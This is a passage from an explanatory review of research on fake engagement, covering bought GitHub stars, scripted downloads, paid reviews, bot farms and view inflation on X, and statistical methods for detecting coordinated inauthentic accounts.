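These figures may not show what fake stars caused. He and colleagues point out that an inexperienced owner might both buy stars and run a project that people lose interest in, which would produce the later decline even if the fake stars had no effect. The early gain is also doubtful, because the regression treats any fake star that the detector misses as real. When He and colleagues tested the detector on a known malware campaign, it caught 76% of the accounts, so a campaign that spread its deliveries over two months could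 look like fake stars attracting real ones. The regression also describes only the minority of repositories that survived, since 84% were active for less than ten days, and its 12,738 monthly observations are fewer than the number of repositories.

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, avoided these problems by assigning stars at random. They picked 100 of 622 newly listed packages of reusable code in the programming language Python. In May 2023, the researchers' acquaintances starred all 100, and the researchers also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of them. By the end of this campaign, the median package had 20 more stars than an untreated one if it received only the acquaintances' stars, and 69 more if it also received bought ones. The researchers tracked downloads until October, and neither group differed significantly from the untreated packages at any check.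 The fake stars also attracted no additional real ones.

In a second experiment, Shen, Sood and Weitzel wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,823 randomly chosen packages 100 times in June 2023, and left 19,142 others alone. This raised the median download count of the chosen packages from about 20 to about 100. The gap between the two groups was 75 downloads after one month, and 74, 72 and 74 at the next three monthly checks. It should have widened if a higher count attracts users.

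In an older experiment, Ward Hanson and Daniel Putler (1996) also raised the download counters of randomly chosen software, but their users were significantly more likely to download the items with the largest increases. Developers in 2023 had more reason for caution because they were choosing code to build into their own programs, where a bad choice can break things or let an attacker in. They could also look at the documentation and the history of changes before deciding. Shen and colleagues note that Muchnik's team also found no herding under IT stories.

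### How both GitHub results can hold

Fake stars produced a small early gain in the study by He and colleagues and none in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. With a group of 25, the experiment would have missed a gain that small. If He and colleagues' estimate held over such a large range, a jump from 1 star to 70 would raise the next month's real stars by about 37%. For a new package that gains one real star a month, that means 1.4 instead of 1.

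The studies also differed in the number of stars bought. Shen and colleagues bought a modest number, and only once, for ethical reasons, since the package owners had not agreed to take part. GitHub then removed the bought stars, and the median for the 25 packages fell from about 70 to 22. Someone who buys stars for their own repository can keep buying more. The owners of the repositories that He and colleagues studied had also chosen to buy stars, perhaps while advertising in other ways, whereas Shen and colleagues chose at random which packages received stars.

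The download experiment rules out a large effect on the median package but not on the mean. Shen and colleagues estimate that the false count changed the median package's later downloads by between −0.1 and 0.1 a day. Over the 145 days they watched, that is at most about 15 extra downloads, when an ordinary package gained about 116. A few hugely popular packages dominate the mean, so the data allow an average effect as large as 611,000 downloads per package. On Reddit, the fake upvote did not move the median post but improved a few posts' chances of becoming hits. If fake downloads work the same way, this experiment could not have detected it.

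### Why past downloads seemed to cause later ones

Shen and colleagues also ran a Granger test, or lead-lag test, which researchers use when they cannot experiment. It checks whether the past values of one series help to forecast another. They applied it to the daily downloads of 6,620 Python packages over three months, separating downloads by people from downloads by automated systems. In 69% of the packages, past human downloads helped to forecast later human downloads at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment found no sign that popularity leads to more popularity, although the Granger result looks like evidence that it does.

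One day's downloads can help predict the next day's without influencing them. Suppose a newsletter recommends a package on Monday, and 50 readers download it that day, 30 on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday, as they read their email. Monday's figure helps predict Tuesday's, although none of these people looked at the download count. If a script had added 50 downloads on Monday and no newsletter had gone out, Tuesday's downloads would have been normal. The experiment in effect runs the script without the newsletter, thousands of times.

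The test also gave too many positive results where a strong link was unlikely. For instance, automated downloads appeared to help forecast human downloads in about a quarter of the packages, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Shared patterns such as quiet weekends might explain some of these results. Shen and colleagues rightly trust the experiment more than the forecast.

The regression by He and colleagues has the same weakness, since it infers influence from the order of events. A study that found real users joining a discussion shortly after bots did would also have this weakness, because the bots and the users might both be reacting to the same news.

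### Reviews that sellers pay for

People who read reviews, unlike those who see votes or stars, often go on to buy the product and can judge it for themselves. Van de Rijt's reanalysis includes a laboratory version of this, in which Robb Willer's team (2009) showed people four fake ratings and then had them taste three glasses of wine. All three held the same wine, but one also contained vinegar. When the fake ratings favoured one of the two untainted glasses, 66% of people ranked it above the other, counting ties as half. When all four fake ratings placed the vinegar glass above an untainted one, only 17% agreed. False praise swayed people when the wines were identical, but mostly failed when they could taste the difference.

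Amazon customers can't try a product before buying it. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied sellers who recruit people in private Facebook groups to buy a product and review it favourably. The researchers collected these requests by hand and tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales ranks. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in the average rating and the number of reviews. The researchers also used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of the fake reviews from the sellers' other actions, and found a large effect on sales.

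After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio take this as a sign that sellers mostly buy fake reviews for low-quality products. The ratings corrected themselves, much as van de Rijt would predict, but only because customers had already paid for products that disappointed them.

The table lists the experiments alongside the two observational studies. "Last measured effect" means the effect at the final check, which in some cases came only days after the push.

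| Manipulation | Early effect | Last measured effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted music chart (Salganik and Watts) | False favourites gained downloads | Correlation with old order back to about 0; top song recovered, second did not | Until the trial ended, with the order still changing |
| One upvote on a news comment (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor) | Next viewer 32% more likely to upvote | Score 25% higher | Five-month experiment |
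| One downvote on a news comment (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor) | More downvotes and more correcting upvotes | No clear change | Five-month experiment |
| One vote on a Reddit post (Glenski and colleagues) | No early check | Mean score up 11% or down 5%; median unmoved by an upvote | 4 days |
| One vote on a Reddit comment (Glenski and Weninger) | No early check | No clear gain from an upvote; 37% loss from a downvote | 4 days |
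| First donation to a Kickstarter project (van de Rijt's 2014 team) | 70% received another donation, against 39% | No more projects reached their goal | At most 60 days, the longest a campaign can run |
| Fake GitHub stars, observed (He and colleagues) | 0.07%, then 0.03%, more real stars per 1% more fakes | 0.04% fewer real stars | Monthly records, 2019–2024 |
| GitHub stars given at random (Shen and colleagues) | No detectable change in downloads | No detectable change | About 5 months |
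| 100 scripted downloads (Shen and colleagues) | Gap no wider than the script made it | No change for the median package; unknown for rare hits | 145 days |
| Bought Amazon reviews (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) | Higher ratings, more reviews, more sales | Lower ratings and more one-star reviews | Until after sellers stopped buying |

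## Do real people see and respond to fake accounts?

Most of the researchers who planted votes or donations did so where people were already looking, but the operator of a bot farm can't count on an audience. A fake account without followers can post all day and reach nobody, and then it can't change anyone's idea of what the majority thinks. The figures that platforms publish are a poor guide to how many people come across fake accounts.

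### Two hundred thousand accounts, ninety posts

On 27 August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) announced that its safety team had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, complaining about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre companies profiting at consumers' expense. X said these posts could manipulate a legitimate debate, but it did not name any of the accounts.

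Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, looked for the Chinese bots that X said had fuelled the backlash against data centres (Stan, 2026, *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*). He searched Clemson's data from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. Most linked to other pages, including local news about an electricity auction, and some carried AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich while families opened their bills. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts, and none had received a like, reply or share. He told Business Insider, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers."

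That claim goes slightly beyond his evidence. People can read a post without reacting to it, and a search for one hashtag misses accounts that didn't use it, so most of the 200 accounts and the rest of the farm remain unexamined. But accounts that X suspended after two or three posts had little chance to find readers. The figure of 200,000 measures how much work the operator did and gives almost no information about the audience.

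The announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September. Far more people must have heard that Chinese bots were criticising data centres than read the bots' posts. The farm may therefore have affected perceived consensus mainly by being exposed, which made real opposition to data centres easier to dismiss as fake.

Former Stanford researcher Renée DiResta argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. She gives the example of six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. Twitter had linked three of them to China and three to Iran. Together they posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. Real Americans dominated the political conversations that the networks were trying to enter.

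A few posts and accounts do much better than average. The most popular tweet from the six networks drew 31,303 engagements. The security company Two Six Technologies found a similar pattern in more recent data, according to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. The typical fake account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, but each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 engagements per post. These accounts mostly wrote their own material, which the other accounts could amplify. An investigator who randomly samples accounts from such a network will almost certainly miss the ones that people read.

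### Views that nobody made

Investigators can inspect likes and replies one by one because identifiable accounts make them publicly, but a view only adds to a counter. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts on fabricated videos ahead of the US midterms. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes the report's description of the clips, in which AI-generated versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacked Democrats.

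The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), which is machine-written, compares how 18 outlets covered a set of videos. Bloomberg attributed the videos to Matryoshka, a Russian state-backed campaign, while AFP's fact-checkers wrote only that they appeared to be its work. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian bots, saw posts jump to 200,000 views in the first hour and then stop rising. But Mother Jones put the likely real audience of one post at a few thousand users.

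Suppose 3,000 people saw a post whose counter shows 200,000 views, and 60 of them liked it. The counter makes the audience look about 67 times larger than it was. It also makes the audience look less interested, because dividing likes by views gives 0.03% instead of the true 2%. There is no simple way to correct these figures without knowing how many of the views were fake. Studies that estimate a network's influence by adding up the views on its posts have the same problem.

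The view counter evidently rose little after the first hour, which suggests that the fake views attracted few real ones. But 3,000 extra viewers would add only 1.5% to a counter at 200,000, so a modest response would be nearly invisible. X may also have stopped recommending the posts once it noticed the jump.

Crudely inflated engagement can be easy to spot. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, found Matryoshka videos on TikTok with ten times more likes than views, the Odessa Journal reported. On Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, the campaign's posts averaged less than one like each. The institute concluded that the campaign had failed to engage real users. A more careful operator would leave fewer contradictions, and views are cheap. NATO StratCom COE got about as many views from its €252 campaign as the Matryoshka posts displayed in an hour. When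 it tested seven platforms, they removed just over half of the fake accounts it had identified, their best result so far.

### Looking from the reader's side

Three well-known studies measured how much of what real people see comes from fake accounts, and their results at first seem to conflict. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018), Chengcheng Shao's team at Indiana University analysed 14 million tweets that linked to 400,000 articles in 2016 and 2017. They classed 6% of the accounts as likely bots, and these accounts posted 31% of the tweets that linked to low-credibility sources. The bots were especially active just after an article appeared, before it had spread widely, and they often addressed users with many followers. People then reshared the bots' posts.

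The study relied on Botometer, so that tool's errors affect its estimate of the share of bots. Its timing evidence has the same weakness as the lead-lag test on software downloads, because bots that post an article within seconds of publication will precede nearly every human who shares it. Shao's team showed that bots were in a position to help low-credibility articles spread, but did not show that the articles would have failed without them.

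In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (2021), Sandra González-Bailón and Manlio De Domenico compared the visibility of verified accounts, bots and ordinary human accounts during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and the Yellow Vest protests in France. Verified accounts, which then belonged mostly to journalists, politicians, news outlets and other public figures, were significantly more visible than bots, and bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts.

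Those results are compatible with Shao's. Most people have few followers, so a bot that posts constantly can easily be more visible than the average person and still be far less visible than a newspaper. Matching ordinary users is enough if the operator wants the bot to pass for one more enthusiastic citizen, but to change what a country believes most people think, the bot has to compete with the accounts that most people read.

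Both studies started from the posts, but Gregory Eady's team started from the readers in a 2023 Nature Communications study of the Russian Internet Research Agency's accounts. They linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the content of their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election campaign. Because the team knew whose feeds they were looking at, inflated counters could not mislead them. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw the most Russian posts, and posts from American news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones in people's feeds. The team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

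This study is the best evidence that a famous operation had little effect on public opinion, and it also shows why. Most people saw little of the accounts, and those who saw them frequently tended to agree with them already. The evidence is much weaker for the few people who saw many of their posts. In a sample of 1,500, 1% is 15 people, too few for a survey to reveal much about how their views changed unless the change was dramatic. The study also covers only one platform and one campaign, so it cannot rule out effects from accounts that reach undecided people or from campaigns that platforms place at the top of a feed.

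### When agreement is staged

Fake support could change people's beliefs if they see it. In *The pivotal role of perceived scientific consensus in acceptance of science* (2013), Stephan Lewandowsky's team told some participants how widely climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. These participants accepted the claim more readily than others did. Other laboratory studies inflated the apparent agreement behind social media posts, and people's beliefs often moved towards the supposed consensus. *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, by Alister, Ransom and colleagues, cites this work but notes that effects appear much more easily in a laboratory. Participants look at the relevant posts with few distractions, and researchers usually measure their beliefs straight afterwards. On a real feed, the fake posts sit among hundreds of others, and their effect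 has to last for days.

To get closer to real conditions, Alister and colleagues built a private social network called Magpie Social, which worked much like X but showed posts in chronological order. They paid Americans to use it for at least half an hour a day for three days, mainly to discuss transgender rights, climate change, AI, and Israel and Palestine. In one week there were no avatars on the network. In two other weeks the researchers secretly ran six avatars, which posted 100 prepared messages with standard left-wing talking points in one week and right-wing ones in the other. The avatars never replied to anyone, and their messages made up less than 5% of the posts. The 311 people who finished the study answered the same 48 questions about their beliefs before and after.

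The table shows how the two groups that met avatars differed afterwards from the group that didn't, after adjusting for their earlier answers. All scales run from 0 to 100. A difference needs to be roughly twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Measure | Left-wing avatars | Right-wing avatars | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own beliefs (higher is more right-wing) | +0.14 | +1.32 | about 0.5 |
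| How far Americans agree with one another | −4.30 | −4.61 | about 2.2 |
| Own position relative to most Americans (higher is further right) | −0.22 | −2.17 | about 1.0 |

The right-wing avatars moved people's beliefs by just over one point in a hundred. The last row is the closest measure of perceived consensus, in the sense of what people think the majority believes. People who had met right-wing avatars placed themselves further to the left of the country than before, as if the rest of the country had moved right. But Alister and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's change in belief and their change in either of the two perceptions. So the experiment does not support the idea that the avatars changed people's beliefs by first changing their view of the majority.

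Alister and colleagues report reliable effects only from the right-wing avatars. But on the question of how much Americans agree, the results for left-wing and right-wing avatars are almost identical, with one just inside the usual threshold for significance and the other just outside it. People in all three groups tended to end up thinking that Americans agree more than they had previously thought, and the avatars on either side seem to have reduced this shift.

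Each of the three groups spent a different week on the network, and everyone in a group talked to one another. The study therefore compares three conversations, but its statistical model treats the participants as 311 independent people. One unusually persuasive or unpleasant participant could have shifted a whole group. The researchers call the results preliminary. The small effects are believable, but showing that the avatars caused them would require repeating the study with many separate groups.

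The avatars' posts received 43% more engagement than the average participant's post, about the same as posts in which participants took a political side. Right-wing avatars drew especially many replies, perhaps because the participants leaned left and wanted to argue with them. The avatars got more attention than the ignored accounts on X mostly because of the setting. People on Magpie had agreed to read and discuss a small feed, and no platform suspended the avatars after two posts. Once fake accounts have an audience, people seem to respond to them, and disagree with them, much as they would with anyone else who has strong opinions.

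### The position works better than the number

Fake votes change both the number beside a post and the post's place on the page. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studied the two separately. The researchers, from the group that audited Reddit's r/popular feed, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of that feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. They rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions. Some participants saw the upvote and comment counts, and the others saw the same posts without them.

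Moving a post from the top of the list to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. If a quarter of people would pick a post at the top, about 17% would pick it in the lower position. Few participants seemed aware of this, as only 4.6% named position as a reason for their choices, while 94% named the content. Showing the vote and comment counts did not significantly change what people picked, and neither did the size of the counts. Position and counts also did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the posts were.

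A fake vote on a feed like this would therefore work mainly by moving the post to where people look, and only weakly, if at all, by persuading them that others approve. That would limit how much fake votes distort perceived consensus, but they would still make the posts they push down less visible.

However, all fifty posts in the experiment had already reached r/popular, and readers may learn little from the difference between a very popular post and an extremely popular one. A count could matter much more on a new comment with one or two votes, as it did on the news site where a single planted upvote raised final scores by a quarter. Participants also chose which posts to read but did not vote on them, so the study does not test whether they would have joined an apparent majority.

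### A prize from a bot

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested a friendlier signal on Reddit itself. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 2,442 fairly new contributors to nine groups. One group got nothing. The other eight got an award, a one-dollar badge that appears under a post or comment, from either an account that looked human or one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The attached message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery. Software ran both kinds of account, so the ones that looked human were avatars.

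None of the eight awards made people post more in the next 12 hours than people who received no award. Users who won a bot's lottery posted fewer and shorter contributions, and those who wrote enough to analyse used a less positive tone. Users praised for moral integrity by an apparently human account received slightly more votes on their later posts. People were much more likely to reply privately to the human-looking account than to the bot, so they noticed who had written to them.

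Oda and colleagues needed a comparison group because they picked users who had just posted. People post in bursts, so activity fell afterwards in every group, including the one that got no award. Without that group, all the awards would have seemed to discourage people.

The evidence that lottery awards backfired is weaker than it sounds. Oda and colleagues planned to adjust for the number of comparisons they made, but reported unadjusted results. Their strongest result compared with the untreated group was a drop in total text length, with a p-value of 0.009, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 110 tries. With eight awards to compare, the planned method would require a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, for the strongest result, so the drop narrowly misses the threshold even before counting the other outcomes. The safest reading is that the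 awards did not noticeably raise activity, and that a small effect in either direction would have been hard to detect with about 270 people in each group.

An earlier experiment on Reddit by Gordon Burtch's team, published in 2022, found that awards encourage people to contribute. It used anonymous awards and groups about three times as large, and Reddit has since overhauled its award system and started charging for it more aggressively. Oda and colleagues also speculate that users have grown more cynical about low-effort gestures now that so many accounts are automated, but they can't separate this effect from that of the changes to the awards. Because they avoided political communities and sensitive topics, their results don't directly show whether fake accounts affect opinions. They show that a fake account can get people's attention, and even a friendly reply, without changing how much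 they post.

### Ties that thinned after a protest

The strongest evidence that bots have a lasting effect on people concerns relationships rather than rankings or beliefs. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) studied Twitter during the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. They collected about 2.5 million tweets from 7 and 8 June 2020, when the protests were near their peak, and linked any two users if one had retweeted or quoted the other. They kept only the core of this network, the 92,078 users who each had at least two links to others in the core, and looked at their activity again in early September.

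Their main question was whether the people in this network stayed connected to one another. For individual users, they measured clustering, the share of a person's contacts who are also linked to each other:

clustering = 2 × links among contacts / (contacts × (contacts − 1))

Someone with four human contacts has six possible pairs among them. If three pairs are linked in June, clustering is 0.5. If only one is still linked in September, it has fallen to 0.17. For whole communities, Li and colleagues used density, the share of possible links between human members that exist. They measured a community's exposure as the share of possible links between its humans and its bots that exist. A community of ten people and five bots has 50 such possible links, so if five exist, the exposure is 0.1, close to the typical level in the study.

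Greater exposure to bots in June was associated with a larger loss of cohesion by September on both measures. The analysis covered 3,291 individual networks and roughly 650 communities. It controlled for their cohesion in May, before the protests, and for features such as account age and activity. The loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement. Li and colleagues argue that bots weakened activism less by changing beliefs than by dissolving the ties that hold a movement together between protests.

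The finding is about differences between networks and doesn't mean that the network as a whole fell apart. Average clustering among the people that users followed rose from 0.055 for June's human users to 0.112 for the smaller group still active in September. People whose contacts had no links to bots tended to gain cohesion, while those with heavily exposed contacts gained less or lost some. Part of the general rise may be due to the data, since the June network contains only protest tweets and the September one contains everything the users shared. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with protest tweets only and found much the same association with bots.

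Nobody assigned bots to communities at random, so something else may explain the association. For example, twenty people who organise marches together may still be retweeting one another in September, while twenty strangers who all retweeted the same celebrity's viral post have moved on. Because bots collect around viral posts, the strangers would have had more bots and lost more links, even if the bots broke none of them. Measuring cohesion in May helps, because the organisers may already have known one another, but if strangers met in June and drifted apart on their own, the bots would still seem responsible. The controls that Li and colleagues describe also leave out each network's cohesion in June. Networks that were unusually cohesive at the peak had further to fall, and if busy, cohesive networks also attracted more bots, some of the decline would be a return to normal.

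Some of the accounts that Li and colleagues counted as bots may have been people. They classed 55% of the core as automated at their main cut-off and 42% at the strictest, and the association held at all three cut-offs they tried. They also required two detection methods to agree, which is more careful than relying on Botometer alone. But the first method was Botometer, and hand checks of flagged accounts have exposed problems with its thresholds. Moving the cut-off doesn't help if the tool mistakes one particular kind of person for a bot, and passionate activists who retweeted hundreds of posts in two days are an obvious candidate. If many of the "bots" were such people, the study would show that networks around hyperactive users broke up faster, but not that automation had anything to do with it.

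When Li and colleagues corrected the individual-level analysis for overlap between networks, the estimated effect of exposure was negative for the movement's supporters but positive for people who were neutral or opposed to it. If bots made conversation between people less rewarding in general, they should have weakened ties in both groups. Li and colleagues suggest that bots target supporters because supporters are at the centre of the network. They also write that the erosion has little to do with what bots say, but their models don't include the content of the bots' posts, so they can't test whether hostile, friendly or irrelevant posts did the harm.

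Even with these doubts, the study raises the possibility that fake accounts could permanently change who talks to whom, even after the trending list has returned to normal. Experiments on votes and downloads would miss this effect. A false lead in a ranking can shrink as new people arrive, but newcomers don't restore a broken tie between two existing users. If two activists stop sharing each other's posts, a feed that favours accounts people interact with may show them less and less of each other. Li and colleagues looked only once after the peak, over two days in September, so they can't say whether the ties recovered later.

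The Magpie experiment gives a small hint of how such damage might begin. Participants posted more overall in the week with right-wing avatars than in the week without avatars, but exchanged far fewer friendly messages such as "how's everyone's day going?" Several people on the left disliked the experience, though participants in general enjoyed the network so much that some asked to stay on after the study ended. The experiment covered only one group in one week, but the researchers knew exactly which accounts were fake.

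## Can a coordinated campaign be told apart from organic sharing?

Unlike the researchers on Magpie, investigators on a real platform have to work out from behaviour which accounts are fake, and a well-made avatar may do nothing odd on its own. Many investigators therefore compare accounts and look for groups that behave more alike than independent people would. For example, six accounts that keep trading the same seven names would stand out, even though it is ordinary for a single account to change its name.

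### From a shared trace to a cluster

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) described a general procedure that later work has built on. Investigators first guess what a campaign would do, then look for the traces it would leave. If they suspect that an operator is promoting a website, they look for links to that site. Other traces include a reshared post, an image, a sequence of hashtags, or the half-hour in which a post appeared. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes an earlier search that connected two accounts if both had retweeted the same post within ten seconds of its publication.

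Investigators then record which accounts left which traces, drop accounts that left too few, and calculate how similar each remaining pair is. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 0 for two accounts with no links in common and 1 for two that shared the same links in the same proportions. If two accounts each shared 20 links, 8 of them in common, and all links count equally, their similarity is 8/20, or 0.4.

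Usually the links don't count equally, because sharing an obscure link reveals more than sharing a famous one. A typical weight is

weight = ln(1 + accounts in the data / accounts that shared the link)

In a set of 1,000 accounts, a link shared by 500 has a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by five has a weight of 5.3.

The next step is to keep only the most similar pairs of accounts in the network. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% or 1% in several of their case studies. Accounts that remain connected, directly or through others, form a cluster, and a person then reads the posts in each cluster to judge what it is.

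The similarity cutoff is the weakest step. Every population has a most similar 1% of account pairs, so a rule that selects them will produce clusters even if nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed using null models to estimate how much similarity would occur by chance.

### Eight links in common

Take the two accounts that each shared 20 links and have 8 in common. If both chose at random from the same pool, then

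expected overlap = 20 × 20 / links in the pool

With 1,000 links in the pool, the expected overlap is 0.4, so an overlap of 8 looks like strong evidence of coordination. But if both accounts belong to readers who share only links from one news site, and that site posted 50 links that month, the expected overlap is 8.

| Links in the pool | Expected overlap | Chance of 8 or more in common |
|---|---|---|
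| 1,000 | 0.4 | about 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 200 | 2 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 50 | 8 | 61% |

The two accounts did the same thing in every row. Only the assumption about where they found their links changes.

The one-in-7,000 chance in the middle row does not prove that two accounts are coordinated, because 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs, and about 70 of those pairs would have 8 or more links in common by luck.

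Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, estimate what chance would produce from the data themselves. They keep the number of items each account used and the popularity of each item, but assign the items to accounts at random. They draw 100,000 such random similarities for each combination of activity levels, then calculate

p-value = (1 + random similarities at least as high as the real one) / (1 + 100,000)

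In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Random draws were that similar less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. Under this null model of random draws, the typical similarity between two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag many people only because they post a lot.

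The null model corrects for activity and popularity, but it draws items from the whole dataset and doesn't account for the site with 50 links. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap it flags may come from shared interests. An investigator can't use the model to determine which row of the table applies.

### Results on known operations

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine sets of accounts that Twitter had linked to influence operations, and on ordinary accounts that had posted on related topics at similar times. They combined the p-values for reshared posts, hashtags and links, then combined the results across all of an account's partners. This worked better than using only the most suspicious partner. That makes sense because fewer than 1% of the roughly 800,000 linked pairs in the Cuban data had a p-value below 0.01, no more than expected by chance.

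The table gives the method's AUC for each operation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Operation | Accounts in it | Active enough to test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 503 | 428 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,658 | 2,822 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 | 0.63 |
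| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 | 0.34 |

The method's average score is about 0.75, but its scores range from perfect to worse than guessing. In the last dataset, it ranked an ordinary account as more suspicious than a campaign account about two times in three. An investigator facing a new campaign cannot know in advance whether it will resemble Venezuela 1 or Iran 6.

The method also needs enough posts from each account. Silva and colleagues required at least ten qualifying posts, which removed half of the operations' accounts and more than 96% of the ordinary ones. This minimum would have excluded the accounts that X suspended after two or three posts about data centres. The filter also left nearly equal numbers of operation and ordinary accounts. Operation accounts are much rarer on a real platform, so more of the accounts at the top of the ranking would be ordinary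 ones, as with bot detectors.

Silva and colleagues do not consider when accounts posted. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) combines timing with several other traces of account activity. Timing should help distinguish coordinated accounts from people who read the same news site. Two such readers would normally share a link hours apart, while a program running two accounts might share it from both in the same minute every time.

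### Where the known cases come from

These test scores depend on Twitter's lists of operations. Bastos describes the archive that Twitter opened to researchers, which covers 115,474 accounts and 57 influence operations removed between 2017 and 2022. Twitter included a network only if it had significant evidence that people linked to a state were knowingly manipulating public conversation, so the archive omits purely commercial campaigns and any operations that Twitter didn't notice.

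This selection probably makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. If Twitter found some networks because their accounts behaved alike, a method that looks for similar behavior should find them again. That would be little evidence that it can find networks whose accounts behave differently from one another. Some of the "ordinary" accounts may also belong to undiscovered operations, and correctly flagging them would lower the method's score.

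Leaked records avoid this circularity because they can identify a campaign regardless of how its accounts behaved. The best-known leaks concern the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm. According to CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), its staff drafted plans in 2022 for spreading content with as little trace as possible, and a Western intelligence service later gave the Washington Post leaked material that included the firm's proposals. In 2026, Bloomberg examined more documents tied to the firm. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites* reports that most of them had no company logo, though officials and researchers thought their content and formatting looked authentic. Bloomberg also confirmed that 42 websites shown in the documents' screenshots existed, nearly all of them at one Russian internet address. This is better evidence of authenticity than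 the formatting because it links the documents to something outside them.

Leaks have their own biases. Whoever passes them on chooses what to include, and contractors are likely to exaggerate their success when reporting to clients, as Tal Hanan probably did in the Team Jorge demonstrations. Leaks are good evidence of who ran a campaign and what they planned, but poor evidence of what it achieved.

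In November 2025 X began to show the country where an account appears to be based, and users soon found accounts posing as patriotic Americans while posting from other continents. The label can expose a false persona, but it doesn't show that two accounts work together or that a government pays for them, since a lone user abroad may want the income that popular posts can bring. Travel or a VPN, which routes a connection through another country, can also make the label wrong.

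Platforms hold the most useful evidence, such as login records. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers one route to public posts and another, under certain conditions, to internal data. In practice, the procedures suit long research projects, are slow and often end in refusal, so they are little help to anyone who wants to check within days whether a sudden wave of posts is genuine.

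### Fans, volunteers and copied slogans

Similarity is evidence that accounts work together, but not that they are hiding it, and many honest people also work together.

Around the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues searched for accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809. The largest group on one day was 404 accounts using Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. These posts were coordinated and automated, but they reflected real support if the owners had signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws. Two other flagged accounts had shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare group.

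Identical posts can come from one operator running many avatars, but also from campaign volunteers pasting a text from headquarters, people copying a slogan they like, or strangers using the share button on a news site. Timing separates some of these cases, but not all, because football fans post the same hashtag within seconds of a goal and activists often agree to post at a set time.

Some traces of coordination have fewer innocent explanations. Pacheco and colleagues also looked for accounts that had used the same name at different times. One group of six accounts had passed seven names among themselves, including names for and against Trump, and posed as fundraisers for both sides. Sincere supporters would be unlikely to do that. But few campaigns leave such clear evidence, so a search limited to it would miss most of them.

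Bot scores would miss many coordinated accounts. Pacheco and colleagues had scores for three of their five case studies, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human.

Investigators can also make the reverse error of treating real people as part of a campaign because bots amplified their posts. Suppose an activist writes 20 popular posts, and 300 supporters and 40 bots reshare them. The clustering step could put all 340 accounts into one group, and a report on a "340-account network" would be wrong about 88% of them. If an investigator instead checked the activist, found a real person and declared the whole wave organic, they would miss the 40 bots.

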